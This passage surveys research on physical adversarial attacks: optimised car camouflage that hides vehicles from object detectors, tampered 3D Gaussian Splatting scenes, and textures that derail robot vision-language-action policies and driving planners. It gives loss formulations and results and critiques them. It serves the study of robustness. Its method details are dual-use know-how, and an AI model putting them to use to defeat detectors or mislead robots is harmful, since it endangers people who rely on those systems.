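The attacker can then print the result on vinyl or stickers without reshaping the car. *RenderBender* notes that covering a large surface is expensive, which is why some attacks have a version that covers only a small area, such as a door.

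*Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization* (Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) started with untextured 3D models and searched for textures that would make classifiers give a chosen wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a tank. The method rendered each object in PyTorch3D against random backgrounds and averaged the loss over six classifiers, taking only about three seconds per texture. Four of the six classifiers had been trained to resist pixel attacks. Including them produced textures that transferred better to other networks and had recognisable features of the target class. A tank covered in ostrich-like feathers may fool many classifiers partly because the image does contain something like an ostrich.

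### Covering the whole car

The first attacks on vehicle detectors worked poorly across the range of angles from which a camera can see a car. Some put a flat patch on or in front of the car. CAMOU (2018) covered the car with one small repeated pattern, and trained a network to imitate the simulator because the simulator supplied no gradients. Dual Attention Suppression, or DAS (2021), used a differentiable renderer but painted only the roof, bonnet and doors, so much of the pattern was hidden from some viewpoints.

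*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) optimised a texture for a car's entire exterior except the glass, tyres and lights. It used 12,500 images of a car from the driving simulator CARLA, each with a known camera position. For every image, it rendered the painted car from the same position with Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, then used a mask to paste it over the original car, as *Tex3D* does.

The attack targeted the object detector YOLOv3. The loss added up three of the detector's outputs: the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the confidence that the box contains an object, and the probability that the object is a car. Another term favoured smooth patterns.

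Wang and colleagues tested the FCA texture on four detectors that they had not used in the search: YOLOv5, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. On average, the share of correct detections fell from 87% to 31%. DAS reduced it to 68%, or to 53% when extended to cover the whole car. Coverage therefore accounts for about 15 of the 37 percentage points between DAS and FCA. Much of the rest may come from the loss function, because FCA attacks a detector's outputs directly while DAS mainly targets classifiers.

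FCA renders its pasted car with Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which doesn't compute shadows, reflections or haze, so the car's lighting may not match the scene around it. The search can then produce colours that work only under the renderer's simple light.

### Matching the light and the surface

DTA (2022) addressed the mismatch with a learned renderer, the differentiable transformation network. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, say that its more photo-realistic images made the camouflage more robust. *CNCA* (2024), which generates camouflage in a style the user chooses, describes how to train such a renderer. The researchers render a car in CARLA in various colours and cut it out of each image. A network learns to reproduce these cut-outs from the car's mesh, the colour, the camera position and a reference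 image. It learns how the surroundings change the way the paint looks, and it passes gradients back to the texture. Like other learned renderers, it may inaccurately render patterns unlike those in its training images.

DTA used a world-aligned projection to put a flat pattern onto a curved car. The projection works like a slide projector fixed in the scene. If a panel's normal makes an angle θ with the projection direction, the pattern stretches by a factor of 1/cos θ, which is 2 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 80 degrees.

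ACTIVE (2023) used tri-planar mapping, which projects the pattern along three perpendicular axes and blends the results. In the standard form, the colour at the point (x, y, z) is

colour = w_x · T(y, z) + w_y · T(x, z) + w_z · T(x, y)

where T is the flat pattern. The weights add up to one, and the largest belongs to the axis closest to the surface normal. Whichever way a panel faces, one of the axes is within 54.7 degrees of its normal, so the stretch along that axis is at most √3, or about 1.7. The formula uses only the position and direction of the surface, so one pattern can cover any model of car. ACTIVE also tried to make detectors give the wrong label as well as miss the car.

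*RAUCA* (2024) objected that these projections don't wrap the pattern accurately around the car, which might weaken the attack in the real world. It returned to a UV map, which assigns each texture point to a fixed place on the surface. It also added weather effects, using a network trained on images of a car in CARLA under varied conditions. The network extracts two maps of environmental features from each image, and the program combines these with the plain output of Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. One map could, for example, scale the paint's colour for shade while the other adds haze or a reflection. Paint of brightness 0.6 in half the light, with haze adding 0.1, would then appear as 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

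*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) extends this method as RAUCA-E2E, which optimises the UV map directly to reduce sampling errors. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* criticises attacks that imitate weather by adjusting the finished image, and instead varies the light, material and viewpoint inside the renderer. On a curved object such as a car, a low sun lights one side and leaves the other in shade, an effect that darkening every panel equally in the finished image does not reproduce.

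Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, found that gradients from different viewpoints can conflict even with better rendering. If one view gives a texture point a gradient of 0.3 and another gives it −0.2, the average is 0.05. The point hardly changes, and that small change weakens the attack in the second view. Their method, GRAC, reweights the gradients to reduce such conflicts.

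### Cars rebuilt from photographs

All of these attacks need a mesh of the target car, and most also need a simulator. Adv3D (2023) instead represented vehicles as NeRFs and optimised adversarial patches on them, averaging over transformations. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that this made the attack more realistic but criticise NeRFs for slow rendering, limited image quality and high memory use.

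Lou and colleagues' own attack, PGA, was the first camouflage attack meant for physical use to build on 3D Gaussian Splatting. PGA fits ellipsoids to photographs of a car and its surroundings, then changes only the colours of the ellipsoids on the car. Lou and colleagues found two reasons why the pattern could differ between viewpoints. Some ellipsoids lay inside the car and became visible from certain angles, so they added terms to the reconstruction that pull ellipsoids onto the surface. An ellipsoid's colour could also vary with viewing direction, so PGA changes only the colour coefficient that does not depend on direction.

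PGA also tries to make the paint independent of the background. A detector uses the surroundings as evidence, and a pattern may work only in front of a particular road. Before each update to the paint, the program therefore changes the background pixels slightly to help the detector find the car again. In simplified form, the search solves

minimise over k₀: max over σ of L(f(I(k₀) + σ ⊙ (1 − M)))

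where k₀ holds the constant colour coefficients, M marks the car, and σ is the change to the background, limited to ε per pixel. L is the detector's confidence in the car. The program stops changing the background once the detector finds the car, because too much help would make the paint difficult to optimise. It works through the viewpoints in turn and moves on as soon as the car is hidden, so that easy views don't take up most of the search.

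Lou and colleagues compared PGA with six earlier attacks in CARLA. They rebuilt the car from simulator images, painted only part of it, and optimised the paint against Faster R-CNN. They measured AP@0.5, a detector's average precision when a box must overlap the true one by at least half. Averaged over four detectors and distances of 5 to 20 metres, AP@0.5 was 0.856 for the ordinary car, 0.443 with RAUCA and 0.229 with PGA. PGA's two main improvements were the consistent colours and the background changes. Leaving out the first raised its AP@0.5 to 0.273, and leaving out the second raised it to 0.305.

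The detectors behind this average differed widely. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 0.83 to 0.04, but the score of YOLOv5, which the search had not used, fell only from 0.90 to 0.47. The attack was also weaker when the camera was lower. Under PGA, Faster R-CNN's average precision was below 0.05 with the camera looking down at 30 to 60 degrees, but 0.21 at 20 degrees, the lowest angle and the closest to the view from another car's camera.

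### The simulated test of R-PGA

R-PGA (2026) extends PGA with relightable reconstruction and hard configuration mining. Lou and colleagues tested it on a larger set of 4,320 CARLA images per attack, covering 6 kinds of weather, 4 distances, 10 camera angles from level to straight down, and 18 directions around the car. All the attacks optimised their paint against YOLOv3, which was also one of the six detectors in the test. The other five were YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, Deformable DETR and PVT.

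| Attack | Main change from earlier work | AP@0.5, YOLOv3 | AP@0.5, average of six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original paint | 0.525 | 0.613 |
| FCA | Full coverage | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| DTA | Learned renderer | 0.346 | 0.324 |
| ACTIVE | Tri-planar mapping | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| RAUCA | Weather and a UV map | 0.187 | 0.226 |
| GRAC | Reweighted gradients | 0.152 | 0.216 |
| PGA | Car rebuilt with 3DGS | 0.032 | 0.157 |
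| RAUCA-E2E | Direct optimisation of the UV map | 0.112 | 0.133 |
| R-PGA | Relightable car, hard configurations | 0.023 | 0.068 |

If 100 images each contain one car, a detector that finds 60 of the cars and draws no false boxes has an average precision of about 0.6. False boxes can lower the score further, so a score of 0.068 doesn't mean that the detectors found the car in exactly 6.8% of the images.

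Some of the averages don't match the paper's figures for individual detectors, which average 0.630 for the original paint and 0.140 for RAUCA-E2E. R-PGA's average is correct. The errors are too small to affect the ranking, and correcting them would slightly increase R-PGA's lead.

The ranking of the attacks supports the claim that realistic rendering matters. FCA, which pasted in a car with simple lighting, hardly affected YOLOv3 even though it had optimised its paint against that detector. FCA did much better in its own tests, although those used different images and a different measure. The comparison has no car with a random bright pattern, so FCA's result is also useful as a control. Unusual paint over the whole body was evidently not enough to hide the car from YOLOv3.

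But the detectors had trouble even with the car's original paint, on which YOLOv3 scored only 0.525. Half of the images came from cameras looking down at 50 degrees or more, and some showed darkness or fog. Lou and colleagues had left the steepest angles out of the PGA tests because detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, do poorly at those angles. All six detectors in the R-PGA test were also trained on COCO. The averages are therefore more informative about overhead cameras than about traffic, for which the results at low angles matter most.

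Lou and colleagues also tested the finished paint on two more recent detectors, DINO and GLIP, which they class as vision foundation models. The effect was much smaller:

| Detector | Original paint | R-PGA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six detectors | 0.613 | 0.068 |
| DINO | 0.899 | 0.742 |
| GLIP | 0.939 | 0.675 |

R-PGA cut the six detectors' average score by 89%, but it cut DINO's score by only 17% and GLIP's by 28%. Its lead over other attacks was also smaller on these two detectors. The best rival attacks lowered DINO's score to 0.767 and GLIP's to 0.689, but it is unclear which attacks these were because the paper's labels for the rivals in this test don't match those in its main test. Under R-PGA, DINO scored 0.742 and still found the car in most images, so Lou and colleagues go too far in concluding that R-PGA compromises even the most advanced vision systems.

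The figures also don't prove that DINO and GLIP resist camouflage in general. The search never used their gradients, and YOLOv3 is a much older detector, so the test measures transfer between very different models. An attack optimised directly against DINO might work far better. DINO and GLIP also scored much higher on the original car, so the paint had stronger detections to suppress. Both were published by 2023, so these results may not apply to the detectors companies use today.

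### Depth networks and people

Paint can also mislead a network that estimates distance from a single camera. The width of an object in the image is

w = F · W / D

where F is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the real width and D is the distance. A car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres fills 90 pixels if F is 1,000. The image gives only the 90 pixels, so the network needs some idea of what the object is and how large such objects usually are. If a pattern made the car look like a lorry 2.5 metres wide, the same 90 pixels would imply a distance of about 28 metres. This is one way in which paint could work, and a network may also rely on other cues, such as where the object meets the road.

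3D²Fool (2024) attacked such networks with a pattern meant for many objects. According to *RenderBender*, the method optimises a flat pattern, converts it into a texture for a 3D object, and averages the loss over transformations. The attacker could then reuse the same pattern on several models of car, as with ACTIVE.

An adversarial texture is harder to design for clothing than for a car because the wearer's body bends. *RenderBender* describes a 2021 attack by Maesumi and colleagues that puts the texture on SMPL, a widely used body mesh with adjustable shape and pose. A UV map keeps each texture point on the same part of the body when an arm moves, so the search can average over poses as vehicle attacks average over camera views. Maesumi and colleagues also divided the mesh into smaller faces to allow a finer pattern. SMPL models the body's surface but not loose fabric, so folds in a real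 shirt may hide or distort parts of the pattern.

Methods developed for cars can transfer to other targets. *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested its camouflage on images of cars, tanks and pedestrians and reported that it reduced average precision by 55%. PGA extended its attack to infrared detectors. Another attack in *RenderBender*, from 2022, put adversarial patterns on 3D objects to help people evade a face-recognition system or impersonate someone else.

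### Patterns hidden in a scene file

PGA left the view-dependent colour of 3DGS unused and R-PGA removed it, because both attacks were meant to be reproduced in real paint. An attacker who tampers with the scene file, however, can use view-dependent colour to make a pattern visible only from certain angles, so that anyone who inspects the scene from other angles will miss it.

Such an attacker alters a digital scene rather than a real car, and someone else's software then renders that scene. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, from the same research group as ComplicitSplat, describes two such attacks, which require different kinds of access.

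CLOAK alters the images used to build the scene. It rendered a car from 210 angles and gave it three appearances: normal paint from 110 angles, road surface from 80 overhead angles, and a stop sign from 20 angles behind the car. A 3DGS model fitted to these images reproduced all three. The detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. YOLOv8 often misses cars from above anyway, so some of the 78 misses might have occurred without tampering. Separating the two causes would have required the same overhead views of an unaltered car.

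DAGGER edits the finished scene and needs white-box access to the detector. It applies projected gradient descent only to the colour coefficients of the ellipsoids on one object. In one demonstration, it made Faster R-CNN label a car as a person with more than 70% confidence after 11 steps. The changes were limited to an L2 norm of 5, which would allow a change of only 0.005 per coefficient if spread evenly over a million coefficients. In other examples, the detector labelled a stop sign as a television, a train or a bird. These demonstrations show that the method can work, but not how often it succeeds.

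ComplicitSplat needs neither the original images nor the detector. Hull and colleagues had their image generator edit about 25 views in the target region, then refitted the scene by minimising

α · Σ_{c in target region} D(r(Φ, c), edited image) + β · Σ_{c elsewhere} D(r(Φ, c), original rendering)

where D measures the difference between two images, β was 1 and α was between 10 and 25. The second sum keeps the false appearance from spreading. Spherical harmonics vary smoothly, so a colour that changes from above also tends to change in neighbouring views. Without the second sum, an altered horse differed visibly from the original just outside the target region, with an LPIPS distance of 0.363. With it, the distance was 0.065. The whole attack took about 36 minutes on one graphics card.

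Hull and colleagues tested six detectors: four versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR. They counted an attack as successful when a detector found the original object in a view but not the altered one.

| Change | Success, all detectors | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car looks like grass | 65.4% | YOLOv3, 42.9% | YOLOv8, 98.0% |
| Car looks like road | 50.7% | YOLOv3, 11.1% | YOLOv8, 100% |
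| Stop sign looks like a clock | 58.6% | YOLOv3, 48.0% | Faster R-CNN, 83.8% |
| Stop sign looks like a football | 40.3% | YOLOv3, 19.5% | YOLOv11, 51.8% |

The figure of 100% is less impressive because YOLOv8 was already poor at detecting cars from above. It had found the unaltered car in only 50 test views, compared with 126 for YOLOv3. On a car captured in the real world, the attack cut average precision from 0.41 to 0.01 for Faster R-CNN, but only from 0.82 to 0.70 for YOLOv3.

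It is also debatable whether the detectors made a mistake. If a scene shows a clock where the stop sign used to be, "clock" is a correct description of the image, and a person would probably say the same. The file is deceptive because it no longer matches the place it is supposed to represent. DAGGER is closer to an ordinary adversarial attack, because its car still looks like a car when the detector labels it a person. A more robust detector might resist DAGGER but would do little against a convincing picture of a clock.

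View-dependent colour mattered less for fooling the detectors than for hiding the change. Hull and colleagues repeated the grass attack with scenes in which each ellipsoid had one fixed colour. Average precision on the altered car stayed at 0.05 for Faster R-CNN and rose from 0.02 to 0.03 for YOLOv8 and from 0.11 to 0.20 for DETR. A car's roof is mostly out of sight from the ground, so even fixed colours there can fool an overhead camera without attracting much attention at street level. Removing view-dependent colour, as R-PGA does, would therefore not be enough to make a downloaded scene safe.

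### Two defences against tampering

Hull and colleagues reported that ComplicitSplat kept 97.5% of its effect against a defence called DEGauss and 93.9% against another called DefenseSplat. The figures come from the share of lost detections that each defence restored:

recovery = (defended − attacked) / (original − attacked)

Across six attacks, the detectors found the object in an average of 70.1% of the original views and 25.6% of the attacked ones. With DEGauss, the rate rose to 26.7%, recovering 2.5% of the 44.5-point drop. With DefenseSplat, it rose to 28.3%, recovering 6.1%.

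The average for DEGauss is misleading because large gains and losses cancel out. It restored 53% of the lost detections when a stop sign looked like a ball, 29% when it looked like a clock and 28% when a horse looked like a zebra. But for the car that looked like road, the recovery was −104%, as the detection rate fell from 28.7% to 3.6%. DEGauss makes small changes to a scene in advance to disrupt later editing, and these changes may have made the car harder to detect. Detection rates on protected but unattacked scenes would show whether they did.

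DefenseSplat has a more obvious weakness against this attack. It was designed to counter small disturbances in training images, and it works by filtering fine detail out of the renderings and building a new scene from them. Grass on a car roof or a clock face on a sign consists largely of broad areas of colour, which pass through such a filter. Neither defence had public code, so Hull and colleagues wrote their own versions and checked them against the published results. The original programs could still behave differently on these scenes.

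A simpler option is for the publisher of a scene to digitally sign the original file. The signature would reveal any later change, including those made by DAGGER or ComplicitSplat, without anyone having to recognise the false pattern. It would not help against CLOAK, because the images are already altered when the publisher builds and signs the scene.

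## Attacks on robots and vehicles that act on what they see

Tests of vehicle camouflage usually score a detector on separate images. A robot or self-driving car determines what it sees next by how it moves, and it can correct a wrong output a moment later. An attack therefore succeeds only if the task fails, for example when the robot never gets the bowl to the plate or the car crashes.

### The closed loop

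Write s_t for the positions of the robot and the objects at step t, T for the texture of the attacked object and g for the instruction. Each step consists of an image, an action and a new state:

I_t = r(s_t, T)

a_t = a(I_t, g)

s_(t+1) = F(s_t, a_t)

F stands for the physics of the scene. This is a closed loop because the output feeds back into the next input. In an open-loop test, the states come from a recording, so the outputs don't affect later states.

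Suppose a gripper has drifted x centimetres to one side of a cup, and its policy normally moves it back by half of x at each step. A texture on the cup adds a sideways push of 1 centimetre per step, so

x_(t+1) = 0.5 · x_t + 1

The drift grows from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 centimetres and levels off at 2. If the gripper can tolerate an error of 3 centimetres, it picks up the cup even though the texture has altered every command. With a weaker correction of 0.2x per step, the same push causes a drift of 5 centimetres and the grasp fails. If the cup leaves the camera's view, the push stops, and with the stronger correction a drift of 2 centimetres shrinks to about 0.1 centimetres within four steps.

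Open-loop scores, which are computed on recorded drives, can mislead about how well a model drives. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested the driving model UniAD at several points during its training and found that the error in its planned path on recorded drives followed a different trend from its success rate when it drove in simulation.

The loop also complicates the gradient. The texture affects an image directly, and it affects it indirectly by having changed the robot's earlier movements:

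dI_t/dT = ∂I_t/∂T + ∂I_t/∂s_t · ds_t/dT

The indirect part requires derivatives of the physics and of moving outlines, which ordinary robot simulators don't provide. Published attacks on robots use only the direct part, with the views to optimise and their weights chosen carefully to compensate for the omission.

### Tex3D and the moments that matter

*Tex3D*, from April 2026, optimises the texture of an object that a robot is handling. Its untargeted attack makes the policy's movements differ as much as possible from those it would make with the original texture T₀:

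maximise over T: Σ_t w_t · (1/M) Σ_m ‖a(I_tm(T), g) − a(I_tm(T₀), g)‖

Here m indexes the M camera views sampled at step t, and w_t is the weight of that step. The targeted attack instead minimises the distance to a chosen sequence of movements that leads the gripper to the wrong place.

The weights are meant to concentrate the search on moments such as the start of a grasp. A trained image encoder turns each frame into a list of features f_t, and the program measures how fast these features change and how abruptly that speed changes:

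v_t = ½ ‖f_(t+1) − f_(t−1)‖

α_t = |v_t − v_(t−1)|

It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the episode, takes the larger as the score s_t, and sets

w_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

In these two formulas, s_t is a score, not a state. With τ = 0.5, a frame with a score of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as a frame with a score of 0. In a sample episode, the paper's weights are 0.90 for grasping, 0.37 for reaching, 0.32 for carrying, and 0.20 each for the start and the end. These add up to 1.99, but the formula's weights add up to 1 over the entire episode, so the paper's numbers were probably rescaled.

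With weighting by visual change, the attack made OpenVLA fail in 88.1% of trials on average, compared with 82.1% for equal weights and 73.7% for random ones. The weighting helps, but other parts of the attack account for most of its strength. Visual change is only a rough guide to importance, since a slow, precise grasp may change the image much less than a gripper swinging quickly through empty air.

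*Tex3D* attacked four policies: OpenVLA, its retrained successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. The tasks came from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, which has suites for spatial layouts, different objects, different goals and long sequences of steps. The table gives the percentage of trials that failed without an attack and under the targeted attack.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
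| OpenVLA | 15.6 → 96.7 | 11.8 → 85.5 | 23.6 → 86.9 | 45.4 → 92.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 → 80.9 | 1.7 → 76.4 | 3.8 → 79.8 | 9.3 → 80.2 |
| π0 | 3.5 → 75.9 | 2.3 → 70.2 | 5.2 → 73.4 | 7.2 → 73.7 |
| π0.5 | 1.2 → 72.9 | 1.8 → 68.3 | 2.0 → 71.3 | 6.0 → 72.1 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 96.7%" is the highest of these 16 results, which average 78.6%. The untargeted attack was 0.8 to 5.8 percentage points weaker in each case.

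Two kinds of control suggest that the optimised pattern caused most of the failures. Painting the object plain green, red, yellow or blue raised the failure rates of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT by at most 8.8 percentage points. Adding random noise to the texture raised no policy's failure rate by more than 9.0 points in any suite. A texture optimised on a single frame made OpenVLA fail in 69.0% of trials and π0.5 in 45.4%. These increases were about two thirds of those from the full untargeted method, so an attack can do much of the damage without accounting for the control loop.

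Optimising over many views helped when the scene changed. A flat patch caused failures in every trial in its original position, but in only 67.4% of trials when the camera angle varied and 63.4% when the object rotated. The *Tex3D* textures caused failures in about 81% to 88% of trials under such changes.

The evidence that the targeted attack controls the robot is weaker. The attacked movements differed from the target movements by an average of only 0.018 for OpenVLA and 0.037 for π0.5, but the paper doesn't give the same distance for an unattacked robot. The distance would be small even without an attack if the target movements were close to normal ones. The table also reports how often the robot failed its task, not how often it reached the place the attacker chose. According to Dai and colleagues, *Tex3D* attacked the π policies through a substitute loss on visual features instead of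 a loss on the policies' actions.

### Optimising on views from the attacked robot

A camera mounted on the robot's wrist moves with the arm, so a single wrong movement can take the adversarial object out of view. Lee and colleagues studied this case in March 2026, using a simulation in which a small policy steers a floating gripper towards a can of tomato soup and the attacker controls the texture of a nearby mustard bottle.

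The views come from the robot's behaviour under attack. At each stage, the program runs the policy for ten steps with the current texture on the bottle, then uses the resulting images and actions to update the texture. The next runs use the new texture, so the views reflect how the attack changes the robot's path. The program starts only from positions where the policy would reach the can if it were not attacked.

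The loss draws the gripper towards the bottle:

L = 1 − cos φ + 0.1 · d

Here φ is the angle between the direction the gripper would point after its next movement and the direction to the bottle, and d is the remaining distance. Another term uses a saliency map, an estimate of how strongly each part of the image influences the action. It rewards textures that raise the bottle's influence and lower the can's.

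The attack lures the gripper to keep the bottle in view. Lee and colleagues compared this targeted loss with an untargeted one that only made the actions differ from normal. Over 500 episodes of 60 steps for each range of starting distances, the policy failed to reach the can in 81.8% of episodes with the targeted loss and 15.2% with the untargeted one. They explained that the untargeted texture disturbs the robot only briefly, and that the policy recovers once the bottle leaves the picture. In *Tex3D*, the choice of loss mattered far less, probably because the robot had to handle the attacked object and a fixed camera usually kept that object in view.

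Some of the difference may arise because the untargeted texture had little effect even when the bottle was in view. It changed the commanded movement by an average of 0.04, compared with 0.45 for the targeted texture, although the main purpose of the untargeted loss was to change that movement. Frames without the bottle also lower the 0.04 average, so measuring the change only in frames that show the bottle would reveal whether the texture itself was weak.

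The targeted attack also succeeded more often in episodes that started farther from the bottle, with a success rate of 65.6% at 25 to 36 centimetres and 97.6% at 69 to 80 centimetres. A longer journey has more steps over which errors can accumulate and leaves less time to recover before the episode ends. Lee and colleagues also found that the order of the training views affected the success rate. Starting with distant views, which fix the broad pattern, and moving on to close ones gave 81.8%, compared with 75.4% for mixing all distances and 69.4% for the reverse order.

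The paper reports no trial with a random texture, but where the gripper ended up is strong evidence that the attack controlled it. The gripper reached the bottle in 80.4% of episodes with the targeted loss and in 0.04% with the untargeted one, and random confusion would not send it there so often. The policy was an easy target, though, because it had learned only to approach one kind of can, and the simplest attack may have been to make the bottle resemble that can. The texture also transferred to policies built on three other image networks, which failed in 70% to 78% of episodes.

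### One texture for ten tasks

*Tex3D* makes a separate texture for each task. An attacker who repaints a bowl can't know what instruction the robot will receive, so Dai and colleagues designed UniTexture, published in August 2026, to use one texture for all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite. UniTexture samples a batch of frames from different tasks, each paired with its task's instruction, and updates the texture 50 times to lower the batch's average loss before sampling again. The frames come from demonstrations of the tasks, so unlike Lee and colleagues' method, UniTexture doesn't adapt to views that appear only after the attack has pushed the robot off course.

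The loss asks for a full upward movement at every step. For OpenVLA, the attack raises the probability of the token for "up". π0.5 generates a short sequence of movements by starting from random noise and following a learned velocity towards a finished sequence. For this policy, the attack takes the normal sequence A, replaces its vertical part with the maximum upward value to get A*, and mixes A* with noise ε:

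x_t = t · ε + (1 − t) · A*

The correct velocity for this mixture is ε − A*. The attack optimises the texture to bring the vertical part of the policy's predicted velocity close to the vertical part of the correct one.

Dai and colleagues painted either a plate or a bowl in the Spatial and Goal suites, which makes four settings per policy with 100 trials each. Averaging their results gives the following success rates:

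| Images shown to the policy | OpenVLA | π0.5 | All eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own images | 82.0% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Original texture, redrawn by the attack's renderer | 78.0% | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| Random Gaussian noise as texture | 65.5% | 96.8% | 81.1% |
| Optimised texture | 41.3% | 55.5% | 48.4% |

Success fell from 90.0% to 48.4% overall, but the policies differed greatly in how much of the loss came from random noise alone. Random noise hardly affected π0.5, so the optimisation caused nearly all of its failures. For OpenVLA, noise alone accounts for 16.5 of the 40.8 points lost. The effect was greatest for the bowl in the Spatial suite, where success fell from 84% to 53% with random noise and to 25% with the optimised texture. The instructions in that suite refer to "the black bowl", which no longer describes a bowl covered in noise.

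This control is harsher than the one in *Tex3D*, where random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate in the Spatial suite by only 9 points. Dai and colleagues replaced the texture completely, while *Tex3D* added noise to the existing one, so the *Tex3D* control may underestimate how much an unusual appearance alone can raise the failure rate.

To test for control, Dai and colleagues computed two actions at every step of an attacked run, one from the attacked image and one from a clean image of the same state. The robot carried out only the attacked action. The average difference in the upward direction, as a percentage of a full upward command, was as follows:

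| Painted object and suite | OpenVLA, noise | OpenVLA, optimised | π0.5, noise | π0.5, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, Spatial | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| Bowl, Spatial | 0.6 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Plate, Goal | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Bowl, Goal | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

The optimised texture clearly shifted π0.5's actions towards the attacker's target in every setting. On OpenVLA, it had little more effect than noise, and in the setting with the most failures it pushed the gripper down. According to the paper's introduction, UniTexture consistently shifts actions towards the attacker's target, which is true of π0.5 but not of OpenVLA. The paper's discussion of the results concludes more cautiously that the textures disrupt OpenVLA without reliably steering it.

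Transfer between tasks and policies supports this reading. On the Spatial bowl, OpenVLA's success rate was 25% with the texture made for that setting, 24% with one made for the Goal suite and 26% with one made for π0.5. The three textures had almost the same effect, which suggests that OpenVLA is generally sensitive to the bowl's appearance. π0.5 still had success rates of 92% to 97% with textures made for OpenVLA.

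Even the attack's "control" of π0.5 is only a bias in the robot's movement. The attack aimed for a full upward movement and achieved at most 17.9% of one. In unattacked runs of the Spatial suite, the average vertical command was 21% downward. A small bias can still ruin a task if the robot can't correct it. In one failed run, the gripper alternated between moving down to correct its position and rising because of the texture. But in the Goal suite, π0.5 completed 77% of the tasks with the painted plate despite a steady upward bias.

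The attacker's choice of direction is also limited. When Dai and colleagues repeated the plate attack with other targets, the robot still succeeded at 33% of its tasks under an upward push, 38% to 68% under horizontal pushes, and 91% under a downward push. They explained that a downward bias often agrees with the normal approach to an object. That explains why the tasks succeeded, but not why the downward push was so weak, at 2.7% of a full command.

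### Shapes that disturb a whole driving system

A self-driving system has more stages at which an error can disappear. Its software usually detects other vehicles, predicts their motion and then plans a path. Sarva and colleagues (2023), in *Adv3D*, searched for vehicle shapes that disturb all three stages. (The paper shares its name with the NeRF-based patch attack from the same year.)

They rebuilt 100 recorded highway scenes for a simulated LiDAR scanner and changed the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead. To keep the shapes plausible, they compressed a library of vehicle models into a few numbers that control properties such as width and height, and kept each number within the range found in the library. The search used Bayesian optimisation, a gradient-free method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next shape. It ran up to 100 simulated drives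 per scene. Each shape's score added up detection errors, prediction errors and the roughness of the planned path over the whole drive.

For comparison, Sarva and colleagues optimised other shapes while the car followed its recorded path. They then tested both sets of shapes with the software driving:

| Shape of the vehicle ahead | Detection, average precision | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
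|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 0.194 | 0.331 |
| Optimised on the recorded path | 88.3% | 0.207 | 0.337 |
| Optimised in closed loop | 80.1% | 0.265 | 0.401 |

The shapes optimised on the recorded path had almost no effect once the car could react. On a second driving system, however, they increased jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from 0.315 to 0.424. The closed-loop shapes increased it only slightly more, to 0.431, so the advantage of closed-loop search varies with the system and the measure.

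In an experiment on ten scenes, detection errors were a poor substitute for driving errors. Shapes optimised only to defeat the detector cut its average precision from 88.7% to 69.6%, but the planned sideways acceleration fell slightly, from 0.261 to 0.239. Shapes optimised against all three stages cut average precision less, to 75.4%, but raised the acceleration to 0.411.

The practical effects were mild. A sideways acceleration of 0.265 m/s² is less than 3% of gravity, and the paper reports effects on comfort, not collisions. An ordinary vehicle may also confuse the detector almost as badly as an optimised shape. In one scene, the optimised shape reduced average precision from 98.7% to 50.3%, while a shape found by trying all 746 in the library reduced it to 52.7%. However, the optimisation needed far fewer drives, and only its shape increased jerk.

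### Controllers and planners after the camera

Other parts of a vehicle's software can override the output of a model that has been fooled. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested flat printed patches on three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator, but the finding matters for any attack on appearance. Two of the programs predict a series of points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turns these into steering. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target, a rule discards their direction and steers towards the target instead. Attacks that made a car stop often worked across programs, but attacks on steering had to be adapted to get past each program's controller and rules.

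An attack can also have a high success rate without causing more collisions. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a patch against four driving planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans on recorded drives. On one drive, the optimised patch had a 100% attack success rate against all four planners. A random texture also scored 100% against one of them, without changing the collision rate. The optimised patch doubled the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%. Those percentages would be consistent with a rise from two collisions to four in 12 scenes, so the result for this drive may be based on very few collisions.

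In newer systems, failing to avoid a detected vehicle may be a bigger weakness than failing to detect it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) examined the collisions of the planner DiffusionDrive in a closed-loop simulator. In 95.9% of them, the system had detected the other vehicle but failed to avoid it. The paper counts a vehicle as detected if the system found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so some detections may have come late. These tests did not alter the vehicles' appearance, and effective camouflage could increase the share of missed vehicles.

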